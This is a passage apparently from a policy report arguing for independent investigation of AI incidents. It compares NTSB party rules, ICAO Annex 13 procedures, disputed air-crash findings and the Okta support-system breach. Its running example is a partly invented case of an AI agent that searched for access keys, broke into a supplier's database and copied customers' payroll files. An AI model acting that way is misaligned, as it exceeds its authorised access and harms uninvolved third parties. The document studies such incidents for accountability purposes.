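An investigator-in-charge runs each inquiry and chooses the parties. A party must have had employees, activities or products involved in the accident and be able to send technical staff who can help. Under the NTSB (2021) regulations, only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, has a right to take part, and only in aviation cases. After an airliner and an Army helicopter collided over the Potomac River in January 2025, the board's parties were the airline, the Army, the FAA, the aircraft and engine manufacturers, and the unions of pilots and air traffic controllers, according to the Daily Journal, and several of them had good reason to blame one another.

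Arden and Mosswell, the invented developer and supplier, would probably both qualify because each has logs and engineers who can read them. Mosswell's customers, whose payroll files the agent copied, would not qualify.

Each company representative then signs the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*. The signer accepts that no party may withhold relevant information, and certifies that they are taking part to help the safety inquiry, not to prepare for a lawsuit. Their company also gives up any later claim of legal privilege over what it receives through the inquiry.

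The board can gather evidence without relying on these promises. Its investigators can enter the site, copy records from any date and question witnesses. They can also subpoena evidence, and a federal court will enforce the subpoena. They alone decide how to test the wreckage. METR and Redwood Research had no such powers at OpenAI, where they worked within a scope the company had agreed to.

The investigator-in-charge divides the work among groups, each led by a member of the board's staff and covering one aspect of the accident. Company engineers must tell the group's leader what they find before they tell their own employer. The group compiles field notes together, and nobody may leave the scene before signing them. A member who still disagrees after discussion signs anyway and writes the objection next to the disputed passage.

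This procedure lets each side object without giving it a veto. Engineers from Arden and Mosswell could together build one timeline from the agent's transcript and the server logs. If they disagreed about whether the intrusion lasted forty minutes or six days, the notes would include both figures and the reason for the difference.

The group's leader later turns the notes into a factual report. The company engineers can comment on a draft, but the leader decides the final text. Any remaining dispute about the facts goes to a technical review meeting. The board puts the factual reports in a public file called the docket.

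Each party may then submit its own findings, safety recommendations and version of the probable cause, which is the board's term for its official explanation of an accident. The party should send copies to the other parties, and the board adds the submissions to the docket. These submissions are separate accounts, but their writers have all seen the same evidence. In the ten-fact example, separate accounts did badly when Mosswell saw little of Arden's evidence. Under the party system, Mosswell would receive every group's field notes, including those of any group that had examined Arden's earlier tests. The investigators could also publish the facts that both companies would prefer to hide.

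Staff at the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) analyse the evidence and draft the report without the parties to the investigation. The board's five members, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, vote on the probable cause, the recommendations and any changes to the draft (NTSB, 2024). They vote at a public meeting where neither the companies nor the victims' families may address them.

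If investigators find a dangerous practice that played no part in the accident, the board can still recommend that the industry stop it. Similarly, a third company reading about Mosswell's old key might learn as much from a second weakness that the agent never used.

### Engineers in, lawyers out

Nobody who holds a legal position, or who represents claimants or insurers, may represent a party. The rule applies equally to everyone, but a manufacturer can send its engineers instead of its lawyers, while a bereaved family usually has only a lawyer to represent it.

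When the board revised its rules, the National Air Disaster Alliance, which represents victims' families, asked it to admit family organisations as parties. The alliance argued that they would balance an industry with a strong economic interest in the outcome. In NTSB's *Investigation Procedures* (2017), the board refused, saying that such groups are not technical experts and that it already has a division that keeps families informed.

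Green and Pounian (2016), in *DC Circuit Court Rules NTSB Crash Investigation Findings Not Subject to Judicial Review*, object that likely defendants help to investigate while victims cannot. Both work for a law firm that represents crash victims, so they have an interest in the matter. But they make the fair point that a family that disputes the board's finding of probable cause has no independent body to appeal to, because a federal appeals court ruled in *Joshi v. National Transportation Safety Board* that courts cannot review such findings.

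The test of expertise makes sense for examining a broken engine. It is harder to defend when the board also keeps outside consultants out of the working groups except in extremely rare cases, because a victim with no experts on staff can almost never hire one to take part. This would matter in AI incidents, where the affected party may be a small firm. The company whose web address matched Anthropic's fictional target may have nobody who can interpret an agent's transcript, and under similar rules it would have to leave that to Anthropic and the investigators.

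### Which documents reach a courtroom

Under section 1154(b) of title 49 of the U.S. Code, neither side in a lawsuit over damage from an accident may use any part of the board's report on that accident. This keeps the board out of decisions about who pays.

Companies have relied on the US law that bars the accident board's reports from being used as evidence in damages suits. In *In Re Air Crash Disaster at Sioux City, Iowa* (1991), passengers and relatives suing over the crash of a United Airlines jet wanted to show the jury the board's report to support their claims, including one for punitive damages. United and General Electric asked the federal court in northern Illinois to exclude every reference to the report.

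The protection doesn't cover the factual reports of individual investigators (Signature Resolution, 2025). The NTSB (2014) regulations define the barred document as the one containing the board's own determinations, such as the probable cause. In *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Technology Company*, the court struck out a board report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it, even though one side had cited the report only for its facts, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*. The ruling depended on which document the facts came from. Rosa, in *Federal Accident Investigations*, warns that a court may exclude an expert who relies on the investigation's findings without doing an independent analysis.

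Suppose that a board investigated the break-in at Mosswell under these rules. A plaintiff could not show a jury the board's conclusion that Arden had ignored two warnings, but could probably show it the factual report, including the finding that Arden's staff twice saw the agent searching for keys and carried on. The bar would do little to reassure Arden's lawyers, who fear the facts more than the board's conclusions. Arden would hand over the records mainly because it had to. The bar does more for the investigators, who can write frankly about causes without worrying about how a plaintiff will use each sentence.

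The law gives some raw evidence stronger protection. The board may not publish a cockpit voice recording, and it releases only the parts of the transcript it considers relevant to the accident. According to Signature Resolution, a litigant who wants the rest must convince a judge, who reads it in private, that a fair trial is impossible without it. Comparable privacy concerns don't apply to an AI agent's transcript, though they might apply to messages between the staff supervising the agent.

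### One voice until the report is out

The parties also may not publish information from the inquiry before the board does, or comment on the cause until its members have adopted the final report. According to the certification guidance, the public will find an investigation credible only if it speaks "with one voice". The board added in 2017 that premature releases can contain errors that take time to correct and that damage public confidence.

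The board has enforced this rule against well-known companies. A UPS cargo plane crashed at Birmingham, Alabama, in August 2013, killing both pilots. A year later, the board removed UPS and its pilots' union, the Independent Pilots Association, because each had publicly given its own analysis of the crash. The investigative groups had already finished their work and the board's members were due to vote about four weeks later, so neither organisation lost much by being removed.

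Tesla broke the rule much earlier. In March 2018 a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, and the driver died. Within days Tesla announced that the car had not detected the driver's hands on the wheel in the six seconds before the crash. The board removed Tesla from the investigation in April. Tesla said it had already decided to leave because the agreement stopped it from releasing safety information to the public. In its final report in 2020, the board found that Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane and towards the barrier, and that the driver had probably been distracted by a game on a phone. Tesla's early statement was true but left out how Autopilot had steered the car.

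The board gave Boeing a milder penalty. A panel had blown out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in flight in January 2024. That June, during a factory tour, Boeing gave journalists unpublished details and its own view of the causes. It also described the inquiry as a search for the person responsible for the work on the panel, although the board was trying to find the cause rather than assign blame. Boeing remained a party, but it lost access to the information investigators were gathering and the right to question witnesses at a hearing in August. The board said it would subpoena any records it needed from the company.

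Losing access hurts a company most in the middle of an inquiry, when it still wants to know what the other participants have found. Losing it near the end hardly matters, and the threat may not deter a company that cares more about the first week's headlines. United Airlines asked for a hearing before a judge or other third party when the board removes a company. The board refused, calling removal a last resort that it rarely needs. The fines in the same rules apply to other breaches, and NTSB (2025) raised the maximum only from $2,058 to $2,111, which would make no difference to a company facing a large lawsuit.

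Keeping companies silent during an inquiry can delay warnings that others need, which is an obvious problem in AI incidents. On the day Hugging Face announced the intrusion, it also advised other companies to keep an AI model ready that they could run themselves. Under the board's rules, it would have needed the investigator-in-charge's approval to publish that advice. The board lets a company share information internally to fix a safety problem, and can itself issue urgent recommendations before an inquiry ends. But an aircraft accident is usually over when the investigators arrive, while other companies may have to defend themselves against the same AI agent within hours.

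### Comments from other countries

An aircraft built in one country and flown by an airline from another can crash in a third. Annex 13, the international standard that makes prevention the sole purpose of an investigation, normally gives the lead to the country where the accident happened. The countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built can each send an accredited representative. Companies take part as advisers to these representatives. If the aircraft was built in the United States, for example, the NTSB represents that country and can bring the manufacturer's engineers.

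Countries whose citizens died have weaker rights and, like families in the American system, mostly just receive information. According to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, their experts may visit the scene, see the facts the lead country has released, and receive the final report.

Annex 13 protects records such as cockpit recordings, witness statements and investigators' opinions. The lead country may not release them for purposes other than the investigation, such as a trial, unless a competent authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to this and future investigations. The report may include them only where they are relevant to the analysis. If AI investigators adopted a similar rule, OpenAI's staff might explain more freely why they saw no need to stop the test in June.

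The largest difference from American practice comes shortly before publication, when the lead country sends a draft of the whole report, including its conclusions, to the other participating countries for comment. If a country replies within sixty days, ICAO requires the lead country to work the substance of the comment into the draft or, if the commenting country wishes, append the comment to the final report. Appended comments should deal with specific technical points on which the two countries could not agree.

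Suppose the draft on Mosswell's break-in says Arden ignored two warnings, and Arden replies that the earlier tests involved a different model. If the records confirm this, the investigator corrects the sentence before publication. If the investigator thinks the models were similar enough for the warnings to count, the investigator keeps the sentence and appends Arden's objection to the report. Arden can't delete anything in either case. Appended comments have contained serious disputes in several famous accidents, but readers can at least compare both positions in one document.

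| | NTSB inquiry | Annex 13 inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Who helps to gather facts | Companies, unions and agencies with relevant expertise | Representatives of the countries concerned, with company engineers as advisers |
| What the victims' side gets | Briefings, but no place in the working groups | Limited access for an expert from the victims' country |
| Who comments on the conclusions before publication | Usually nobody outside the board | The participating countries, within sixty days |
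| Where a disagreement appears | In a party's submission in the docket | In the amended text or in an appended comment |

Airlines for America, which represents US carriers, asked the NTSB to share its drafts with the parties in a similar way. The board answered in 2017 that it would share drafts when it thought an investigation would benefit, but would not make this a rule. The board loses a chance to catch errors when it doesn't share a draft, but a company that knows what the draft says can lobby against it. The Congressional Research Service (2006) reported concern that industry was already trying to influence the wording of the board's findings.

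Many investigations under Annex 13 don't end in a published report. The lead country should publish a preliminary report within 30 days and, as DAC Beachcroft explains, a final one within twelve months where practicable. But the International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, counted final reports for only 48% of accidents since 2018, according to CAPA's *ICAO updates accident investigation framework to address conflicts of interest*. Some reports may be missing because the accidents were recent, but that can't explain most of them.

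As a partial remedy for such delays, a participating country can ask the lead country for permission to publish its own statement on the safety issues. If it gets no reply within 30 days, it should publish after coordinating with the other participating countries, according to a summary of the rule by IFALPA, the international pilots' federation. A similar clause would suit a joint account by two companies, because neither could then suppress it by never answering.

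In 2026 ICAO amended Annex 13 to deal with conflicts of interest among investigators. ICAO was concerned that countries had ended some inquiries or transferred them entirely to other organisations, leaving the safety report late or unwritten. Under the amendment, a country whose neutrality is in doubt can hand the inquiry to another country or a regional body, or invite outside observers, according to The Bangladesh Monitor's *ICAO updates global standards for aircraft accident investigations*. The amendment also calls for immediate and unrestricted access to evidence. It does not take effect until 23 November 2028, The Tribune reported.

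### The study that Boeing withheld

The American system faced serious questions after TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded near New York in 1996. Investigators suspected that fuel vapour had ignited in the centre tank. Boeing, a party to the investigation, told them it had no studies that proved or disproved this theory, but it had studied the problem in military versions of the 747 and had not handed the study over.

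Hall responded to the political pressure that followed by commissioning RAND, a research institute, to examine how the board worked. The study cost $400,000, according to Aviation Week's *The Safety Board Study*. Salon (1999) reported that defenders of the party system argued that every party has a conflict of interest, so the conflicts balance out. Critics answered that the board had too little control over companies holding evidence against themselves.

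The defenders' argument is close to the economic theory of rival reporters and has the same weakness. An airline or a pilots' union may be eager to show that the aircraft was at fault, but it can't produce a study it has never heard of. Similarly, an organisation harmed by an AI system probably won't know which training records the developer has.

RAND's *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000) concluded that the party process works well in most circumstances, although its conflicts of interest may jeopardise the integrity of an investigation, or appear to. It also criticised the board's training, equipment and control of information. It recommended that the board strengthen the party process rather than abandon it, and publish broader statements of causes. The report supports using company experts under supervision, but RAND could not compare the system with a board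 that did not use them. In 2006, the Congressional Research Service noted that some experts still wanted the board to use government laboratories and universities instead of companies.

The board has never accepted the main criticism, that the party process involves a conflict of interest. In 2017 it argued that there is no conflict because its investigations are not adversarial, they have no legal consequences, and the parties take no part in the analysis. The second reason is doubtful, since lawyers can use the factual reports in court, and each representative signs a certification acknowledging this. The third is a good reason, but excluding companies from the analysis doesn't help if they have kept a fact out of the evidence.

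The board did tighten one rule that year. A party that reviews its own procedures because of an accident must now tell the investigator-in-charge and hand over the findings. Boeing, General Electric and others had objected that this could delay safety improvements or expose privileged advice. As a compromise, the company marks the privileged passages, and the board decides whether they are relevant and whether the public needs to see them. The rule goes further than anything an AI developer has had to accept, and it would cover the kind of internal review OpenAI carried out after July. It does not cover an older study like Boeing's, whose disclosure still depends on the general duty not to withhold information.

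The board is still short of staff, and an understaffed investigator depends more heavily on whoever is already at the scene. Arnolt Center's *Fly By* reports that the news programme InvestigateTV analysed the board's records and found that, in recent years, the board had left the work at the scene to the FAA or others in roughly one in five fatal crashes.

### Cars that drive themselves

The board has already investigated accidents caused partly by software that makes its own decisions. In March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The investigators found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The board gave the probable cause as the inattention of the safety driver, who was looking at a phone, and listed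 Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors.

Police officers at the roadside could have found the phone, but finding the software fault required access to Uber's data. Once the fault was known, other developers could check their own systems for it.

In January 2026 the board opened an inquiry into Waymo, whose driverless taxis had passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. The board's regulations allow it to investigate recurring problems, and OpenAI's staff saw warnings of that kind in May and June, before the attack on Hugging Face. But the board's authority covers only transport, so it could not investigate an agent that breaks into a database. This is why CSET and others have proposed a separate body for AI.

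## Accident findings that the parties rejected

An independent accident board can't make the parties accept its conclusions. In five well-known air accidents, governments, companies, pilots' groups or families openly disputed the official investigators' findings.

These five cases are a biased sample, because people remember them for the arguments and most inquiries attract no such attention. We therefore can't use them to estimate how often a neutral report fails to settle a conflict. Three also involve a suspicion that a pilot crashed the aircraft on purpose, which gives the pilot's family, airline and country unusually strong reasons to object. The cases can still help us learn what people go on disputing once they have the same evidence.

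### Two reports on EgyptAir 990

On 31 October 1999 an EgyptAir Boeing 767 flying from New York to Cairo crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 217 people on board. It came down in international waters, which gave Egypt, as the country of registration, the right to lead the inquiry. Egypt handed the whole inquiry to the NTSB the same day. According to EBSCO, the Egyptians were 5,000 miles away and did not have the resources for the job.

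NTSB's *EgyptAir Flight 990* (2002) reconstructs the last minutes from the flight recorders. The relief first officer had taken over the right-hand seat much earlier in the flight than usual. He was alone in the cockpit when the autopilot disconnected. Eight seconds later the throttles moved to idle and the nose dropped. He quietly said "I rely on God" eleven times in about a minute and a half. The captain came back asking what was happening, and the dive began to ease. Then the two elevators, the tail surfaces that raise or lower the nose, moved in opposite directions. The engines' fuel switches went to cutoff, and the captain repeatedly said "Pull with me."

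The NTSB studied four possible mechanical failures in depth. None reproduced the recorded movements, and pilots in a simulator could recover from all of them. The NTSB concluded that the two pilots were working against each other at the controls, and gave the relief first officer's control inputs as the probable cause. It did not determine why he made them.

The Egyptian Civil Aviation Authority's *Report of Investigation of Accident* took much of its factual material from the NTSB's public file but reached the opposite conclusion. It denied that the relief first officer had deliberately put the aircraft into a dive. It pointed to broken rivets in two mechanical links controlling the right elevator, and suggested that he might have been avoiding an unknown object. Learmount, an aviation journalist, reported that the Egyptian team admitted it could not confirm a double failure in the elevator's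 power units but called it a "plausible cause". In a later article, Learmount noted that the two sides' interpretations agreed only on the aircraft's flight path.

The parties also disagreed about three syllables that the cockpit recorder picked up about eleven seconds after the captain left. Of the group transcribing the tape, four Arabic speakers heard something like "control it", an English speaker heard something like "hydraulic", and the other five could make out no words. The Egyptian authority argued that nobody had established how many people were in the cockpit. The NTSB found that the voice resembled the relief first officer's more than any other it tested, and considered it extremely unlikely that a second person would have stayed silent during the dive.

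The NTSB makes the stronger case about who moved the controls. A mechanical fault in the elevators would not explain why somebody pulled the throttles back by hand just before the nose dropped, or why the relief first officer showed no surprise. Egypt was right that nobody had established a motive, but the NTSB had not claimed to know one. Much of the public argument was about suicide, which is not part of the official finding.

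### Why Egypt did not trust the inquiry

Each country had something to lose, because the Egyptian state owned EgyptAir and the United States was home to Boeing and to the FAA, which had approved the 767's design. The Egyptian Gazette's *US publishes report on crash of EgyptAir plane off Massachusetts coast* accused the American investigators of hiding a technical defect to protect Boeing's reputation. While the inquiry was still open, the Egyptian Pilots' Federation wanted the NTSB to hand it to a third party, according to Reuters' *EgyptAir Claims Technical Problem Caused the Crash*.

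Egypt's formal response, which the NTSB printed at the back of its own report, also objects to how the NTSB behaved. It alleges that within two days of recovering the recorders, NTSB officials leaked material from the cockpit recording and publicly suggested a deliberate act. The officials had relied on a poor translation from Arabic, which rendered "I rely on God" as "I place my fate in the hands of God", a phrase that sounds much more like a farewell. The NTSB accepted the correction, but by then the story had spread. The NTSB later removed UPS and Tesla from investigations for speaking too early.

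Egypt also complained about evidence it did not receive. It made 18 requests for radar data, and the Americans refused eight because the material was classified. It wanted wind-tunnel tests at higher speeds because Boeing's validated data stopped at 91% of the speed of sound and the aircraft had reached about 99%. Boeing supplied limited results in May 2001, a month after Egypt received the draft report.

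The refusal to share radar data probably damaged the NTSB's case more than the merits of the Egyptian theory warranted. The NTSB and FAA dismissed the unexplained radar signals as clutter, but Egypt could not check this and so had no reason to give up the idea of an unknown object. An AI developer that redacts part of an investigator's report takes a similar risk, because readers may suspect that the missing passage supports whatever theory they already hold.

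### Checking the rivets without agreeing on the cause

Egypt got some of the safety work it wanted while the argument continued. In June 2000 its aviation authority asked the FAA directly, in writing, to review the design of the 767's elevator controls and examine the broken links. Lopez and Norris reported that by August Boeing had admitted finding a fault in its elevator control tests.

The FAA then gave airlines 30 days from 11 September to check the rivets on about 800 aircraft. FAA (2000) said that airlines had reported broken rivets on three 767s and that a routine hydraulic test might not detect them. If two links on one side failed, the aircraft could pitch sharply, though the crew could recover. If three failed, the crew might lose control. The FAA also said it had no factual information connecting the problem with the crash off Massachusetts. According to the US Department of Transportation,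 the FAA ordered repeated tests in 2001 and later replaced both orders with a rule based on a permanent modification.

Egypt credits its own letter for the FAA's first two orders, but in them the FAA mentions only the reports of broken rivets, so the letter's influence is uncertain. More importantly, the FAA could describe a hazard and require a repair without deciding whether the hazard had caused the crash. Arden and Mosswell could do the same with the old access key, so that every customer could cancel its unused keys while the two companies were still arguing about whose fault the break-in was.

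In April 2000 the NTSB made the more ambitious recommendation that airliner cockpits have video recorders, which might have shown who was present and who moved the controls. The proposal made no progress, and two years later the NTSB still classed the FAA's response as unacceptable.

### SilkAir 185 and the refusal to name a cause

The NTSB objected to the findings on an earlier accident. On 19 December 1997 a Boeing 737 belonging to the Singaporean airline SilkAir dived from 35,000 feet into the Musi River in Indonesia, killing all 104 people on board. The cockpit voice recorder had stopped about seven minutes before the dive, and the flight data recorder about half a minute before it. Radar showed the aircraft falling to 19,500 feet in 32 seconds.

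Indonesia led the inquiry. Flight Safety Foundation's *Official Report Provides No Conclusions About Cause of SilkAir B-737's Fatal Plunge* (2001) reports that investigators recovered about 73% of the wreckage by weight, but not the panels that held the circuit breakers. In the simulator, no single control failure matched the radar track, but a combination of control movements did, "among other possibilities". The wreckage also showed that the aircraft had been trimmed nose-down to the limit of the pilots' electric switches.

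The Indonesian committee concluded that it had no evidence to explain the accident. The NTSB thought the same evidence pointed to intentional action, more likely by the captain than the first officer. CBS News reported that Oetarjo Diran, the chief investigator, replied, "I cannot prove that assumption."

NTSC's *SilkAir Flight MI 185* (2000), the Indonesian committee's final report, includes comments from the American investigators, the NTSB, in an appendix. Passages from the draft appear above the comments and Indonesian replies below, so readers can easily find the exact points of disagreement. One was why the data recorder stopped. The NTSB argued that the recorder had not lost its electricity supply, because two other devices on the same circuit were still working afterwards, so someone could have pulled its circuit breaker. One device was a radio transponder, which sends an aircraft's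 identity and altitude to radar stations. The Indonesian committee replied that the aircraft had two transponders on different circuits and that nobody could confirm which was in use. Its reply does not mention the other device, a motor that adjusts the controls at high speed, which was the NTSB's stronger evidence.

The two sides also disagreed about what belonged in the report. Six months before the crash, the captain had pulled the voice recorder's circuit breaker before a flight to preserve a conversation as evidence in a company inquiry. He reset it before take-off, but the airline removed him as an instructor. The NTSB wanted the report to emphasise this incident. Indonesia replied that it had "no bearing on this accident", and left out other personal details as irrelevant under Annex 13. But the relevance of the captain's history depended on whether he had caused the crash, which the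 two sides disputed.

Another example is the captain's mortgage insurance, which took effect on the day of the crash. The Indonesian draft said that the insurer had not told him the start date. The NTSB wanted to add that he had been told the policy would start when the insurer received his first payment, and his cheque was dated three days before the crash. Both statements could be true, but either one alone gives a different impression. He had applied for the policy because his lender required it, which is normal in Singapore.

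Indonesia did not settle the matter, although it had less at stake than the other countries because neither the airline nor the manufacturer was Indonesian. The United States had an interest in clearing the 737, whose rudder was already under suspicion after other accidents, and Singapore had an interest in clearing the crew. Singapore accepted the Indonesian report. Its police had looked for suicidal tendencies or a motive among the crew and found no evidence of either, according to the Singapore High Court (2001).

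It still made recommendations, including a review of why recorders stop in flight, better training in recovering from high-speed dives, and automatic systems to keep aircraft below their speed limit. It also proposed a regional arrangement to help countries that lack the resources to investigate alone. None of the recommendations that the Flight Safety Foundation lists concerns pilots' mental health or money troubles. An investigator that won't name a cause can still suggest improvements, but it may miss those that depend on a theory it declined to adopt.

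### American 587: dividing the blame

The crash of American Airlines flight 587 led to a commercial dispute between American and Airbus. On 12 November 2001, the Airbus A300 flew into another aircraft's turbulent wake shortly after leaving New York. The first officer pushed the rudder pedals back and forth until the tail fin broke off. The crash killed 265 people, five of them on the ground. Both companies accepted this sequence of events.

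American Airlines and Airbus disagreed about why the first officer of Flight 587 had used the rudder so hard. American blamed the A300's sensitive pedals and said Airbus had not properly warned airlines about them. Airbus blamed American's training, which it said encouraged pilots to use too much rudder. Both companies were parties to the NTSB's inquiry, so their submissions went into the public file.

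In 2004 the NTSB gave the first officer's "unnecessary and excessive" pedal movements as the cause and listed the rudder design and American's training programme as contributing factors. American and Airbus could each cite parts of the finding against the other. The NTSB faulted the airline's pilot and training even though the United States was home to both the airline and Airbus's main rival.

The NTSB issued its most urgent safety advice before it reached its finding. In February 2002 it recommended that airlines warn pilots that rapid, alternating rudder movements could break an aircraft's tail even at speeds they thought were safe. The FAA did not require a change to the aircraft itself, either to the rudder controls or by adding a cockpit warning, until 2012. Airlines could warn pilots whoever was to blame, but a redesign costs money and implies that the original design was inadequate.

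### Ethiopian 302 and the outdated link

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. Investigators on all sides accepted that a sensor gave a false reading and that software called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. MCAS had also contributed to the crash of a Lion Air 737 MAX five months earlier.

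The remaining arguments were about the sensor and the crew. Ethiopia, whose government owns the airline, attributed the false reading to an electrical fault, but the NTSB thought a bird had probably hit the sensor. The NTSB and the French accident bureau, the BEA, wanted more in the report about how the crew had handled the emergency. An electrical fault would add to the criticism of Boeing, while faulting the crew would reflect badly on the airline.

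The NTSB commented on a first draft of Ethiopia's report, found the revised draft inadequate and sent longer comments. Ethiopia should have incorporated these or, as the NTSB had asked, appended them. The final report instead contained a link to an earlier version of the comments (NTSB, 2022). The NTSB published the longer comments on its own website on the day it received the report. The BEA published its comments separately in January 2023.

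The final report also differed significantly from the last draft that the NTSB had seen, so even the newer comments partly addressed outdated text. In the EgyptAir 990 investigation, Egypt also objected to a draft. It described the draft as blaming the relief first officer's "deliberate action", while the published report blames his "flight control inputs" and leaves the reason open. The two printed texts don't show whether the NTSB softened its wording after reading Egypt's response or Egypt was paraphrasing.

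Regulators grounded the 737 MAX within days of the crash, and the FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software. That change was the main repair, so the dispute could no longer delay it by the time Ethiopia published its report in December 2022.

### Air India 171: a dispute before the final report

People disputed the cause of the Air India flight 171 crash long before investigators were ready to name one. The Boeing 787 crashed seconds after leaving Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. In a preliminary report a month later, India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau found that the two engine fuel switches had moved to cutoff about a second apart, just after take-off. On the cockpit recording, one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other said he had not.

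The bureau summarised this exchange without giving the full transcript or identifying the speakers. A few days later the Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with American officials' early assessment, that the recording suggested the captain had moved the switches. The Indian bureau criticised the coverage as selective and unverified, and the head of the NTSB called such reports premature. The Federation of Indian Pilots objected to what it saw as an attempt to blame the crew.

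The captain's father and the federation then asked India's Supreme Court to order an inquiry led by a retired judge. In November 2025 one of the court's judges told the father that nobody could blame his son. Some passengers' families had meanwhile sued Boeing and Honeywell, which made the switches, in the United States, arguing that the switches could move by accident.

Air India is a private company, but the accident bureau belongs to the same ministry as the country's aviation regulator, so critics could question the bureau's independence. The preliminary report made no recommendations to 787 operators, though it mentioned an American advisory from 2018 about the locks on similar switches. India's regulator ordered airlines to inspect the locks two days after the report came out.

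The bureau published only a summary of the pilots' exchange, which may have made the leak more damaging because readers knew that an accusation existed but not who had made it. The bureau could have withheld the exchange until it was ready to explain it, or published enough for readers to judge the leak. An AI developer faces a similar choice about publishing an agent's written reasoning. A short extract released early can convince readers of an explanation before anyone has checked it against the rest of the transcript.

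### Facts, causes and blame

| Accident | Main dispute | Lead country's own interest | Where objections appeared | Safety action despite the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgyptAir 990 | Whether a pilot or a fault moved the elevators | Home of Boeing | Attached to the US report, and in Egypt's own report | Rivet checks on 767s |
| SilkAir 185 | Whether the evidence was enough to name a cause | Little | Appendix with Indonesia's replies | Recommendations on recorders, training and automatic controls |
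| American 587 | How to divide blame between training and design | Home of the airline | The companies' submissions in the public file | Warning about rudder use |
| Ethiopian 302 | Why a sensor failed, and how much the crew's actions mattered | Owner of the airline | Outdated US comments by link, newer US and French comments online | Grounding and new software |
| Air India 171 | Who or what moved the fuel switches | Regulator and investigators in one ministry | Press statements and court filings | Switch inspections |

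In all five cases the opposing sides worked from mostly the same physical evidence. Some disputes were about facts, such as what had hit or broken the sensor on the Ethiopian Airlines plane, or which transponder was on in the SilkAir plane, but the larger ones were about what the facts implied. American Airlines and Airbus came closest to arguing purely about blame, since they agreed on what had broken the tail but disagreed about who should have prevented it.

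The accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion likewise agree on the break-in and differ mainly on the motive. A neutral investigator could probably get Arden and Mosswell to accept one timeline, but the argument about the cause would probably continue. Publishing the timeline first would help, because neither company could then delay it by disputing the rest.

The lead country's neutrality mattered less than one might expect. Indonesia had little to gain from either answer, yet the NTSB still rejected Indonesia's conclusion. Egypt had itself chosen the NTSB but later called for the inquiry to be reopened, VOA reported. But a lead country with an obvious interest gives its opponents an easy objection, which Egypt could raise without proving the NTSB's analysis wrong.

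Printing the dissent did not change the official finding in any of the four completed inquiries, but it helped later readers. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 737-36N 9V-TRF, Friday 19 December 1997*, a database entry on the SilkAir crash, gives the Indonesian conclusion followed by the American one, so anyone who looks up the accident there learns that the cause is disputed. A reader of the news at the time could have been misled, because ABC News' *SilkAir Crash Was Probably Intentional* stated that Indonesia had ruled out suicide, when Indonesia had only declined to name a cause.

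The SilkAir appendix is the most useful of these printed disputes because it puts each objection beside the passage it concerns and includes replies to most of them. Egypt's response to the NTSB is much harder to use. It mixes a serious point about rivets with complaints about leaks and a long list of unanswered requests, and readers have to search the main report to see whether the NTSB dealt with any of them.

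## Breach reports and disputed postmortems between companies

The countries that argued over those air crashes had mostly examined the same evidence. When a software supplier's failure harms its customers, the supplier usually holds the decisive logs, and each customer sees only its own systems. Arden and Mosswell would be in the same position, so in this respect breaches and outages between ordinary companies are a closer comparison than air crashes.

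### Customers who worked it out before the supplier

Okta runs login systems for more than 18,000 companies. In autumn 2023 an intruder spent nearly three weeks reading files that customers had uploaded to Okta's support system for troubleshooting. Some of these files contained session tokens, which keep a user logged in and let anyone who copies them act as that user. *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023), written by Okta's chief security officer, reports that the intruder opened files from 134 customers and took over the sessions of five. Three of those five (BeyondTrust, 1Password and Cloudflare) published their own accounts.

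| Date in 2023 | The customers' accounts | Okta's account |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | 1Password detects someone using its administrator's session | Staff suspect malware or a fake login page at 1Password |
| 2 and 3 October | BeyondTrust reports an attack, then asks for Okta's security team because it suspects a breach there | BeyondTrust reports suspicious activity |
| 13 October | BeyondTrust finds discrepancies in Okta's logs and repeats its warning | BeyondTrust supplies the intruder's internet address |
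| 17 October | No entry | Staff disable the account the intruder had used |
| 18 October | Cloudflare detects an attack | Staff notice that their logs lack the intruder's final hours |
| 19 October | Okta confirms the breach to BeyondTrust | Staff identify Cloudflare as a target and alert all customers |

Okta's timeline does not show how firmly its customers had warned it. BeyondTrust had ruled out its own systems as the source of the leak by 3 October, and it kept pressing Okta for another sixteen days (BeyondTrust, 2023). In The Record's *Okta defends 2-week gap in response to identity token theft*, Bradbury replied that Okta had started investigating immediately, but that the customers' initial findings "only got us so far".

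Okta's technical explanation for the delay is convincing. Opening a file from a support case creates one type of log entry, and opening it from the system's general list of files creates another. The intruder used the general list, while Okta's staff were checking the entries linked to support cases.

The same gap misled 1Password. According to its internal *Security Incident report* (2023), staff downloaded the file from the support case to check that Okta's logs would record the download, which they did. Since the logs recorded nobody at Okta opening the file before the attack, 1Password cleared Okta's support engineer, and its leading theory became that one of its own employees' laptops was infected. The test was sensible but apparently didn't cover the route the intruder took. An affected party that depends on the other side's logs can therefore wrongly blame itself. 1Password withdrew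 the theory in an addendum dated 21 October, and Canahuati (2023), in *Okta Support System incident and 1Password*, notes that the company revised the report again after Okta sent more logs.

BeyondTrust saw the intruder's IP address on 2 October. Okta used that address to find the misused account, but says it received it only on 13 October. Neither company explains the eleven-day gap, and BeyondTrust's timeline doesn't mention sending the address. BeyondTrust may have sent it earlier without Okta noticing, or nobody may have thought to ask for it. Other companies could learn a lot from an explanation, which the two companies could have worked out by comparing emails before publishing.

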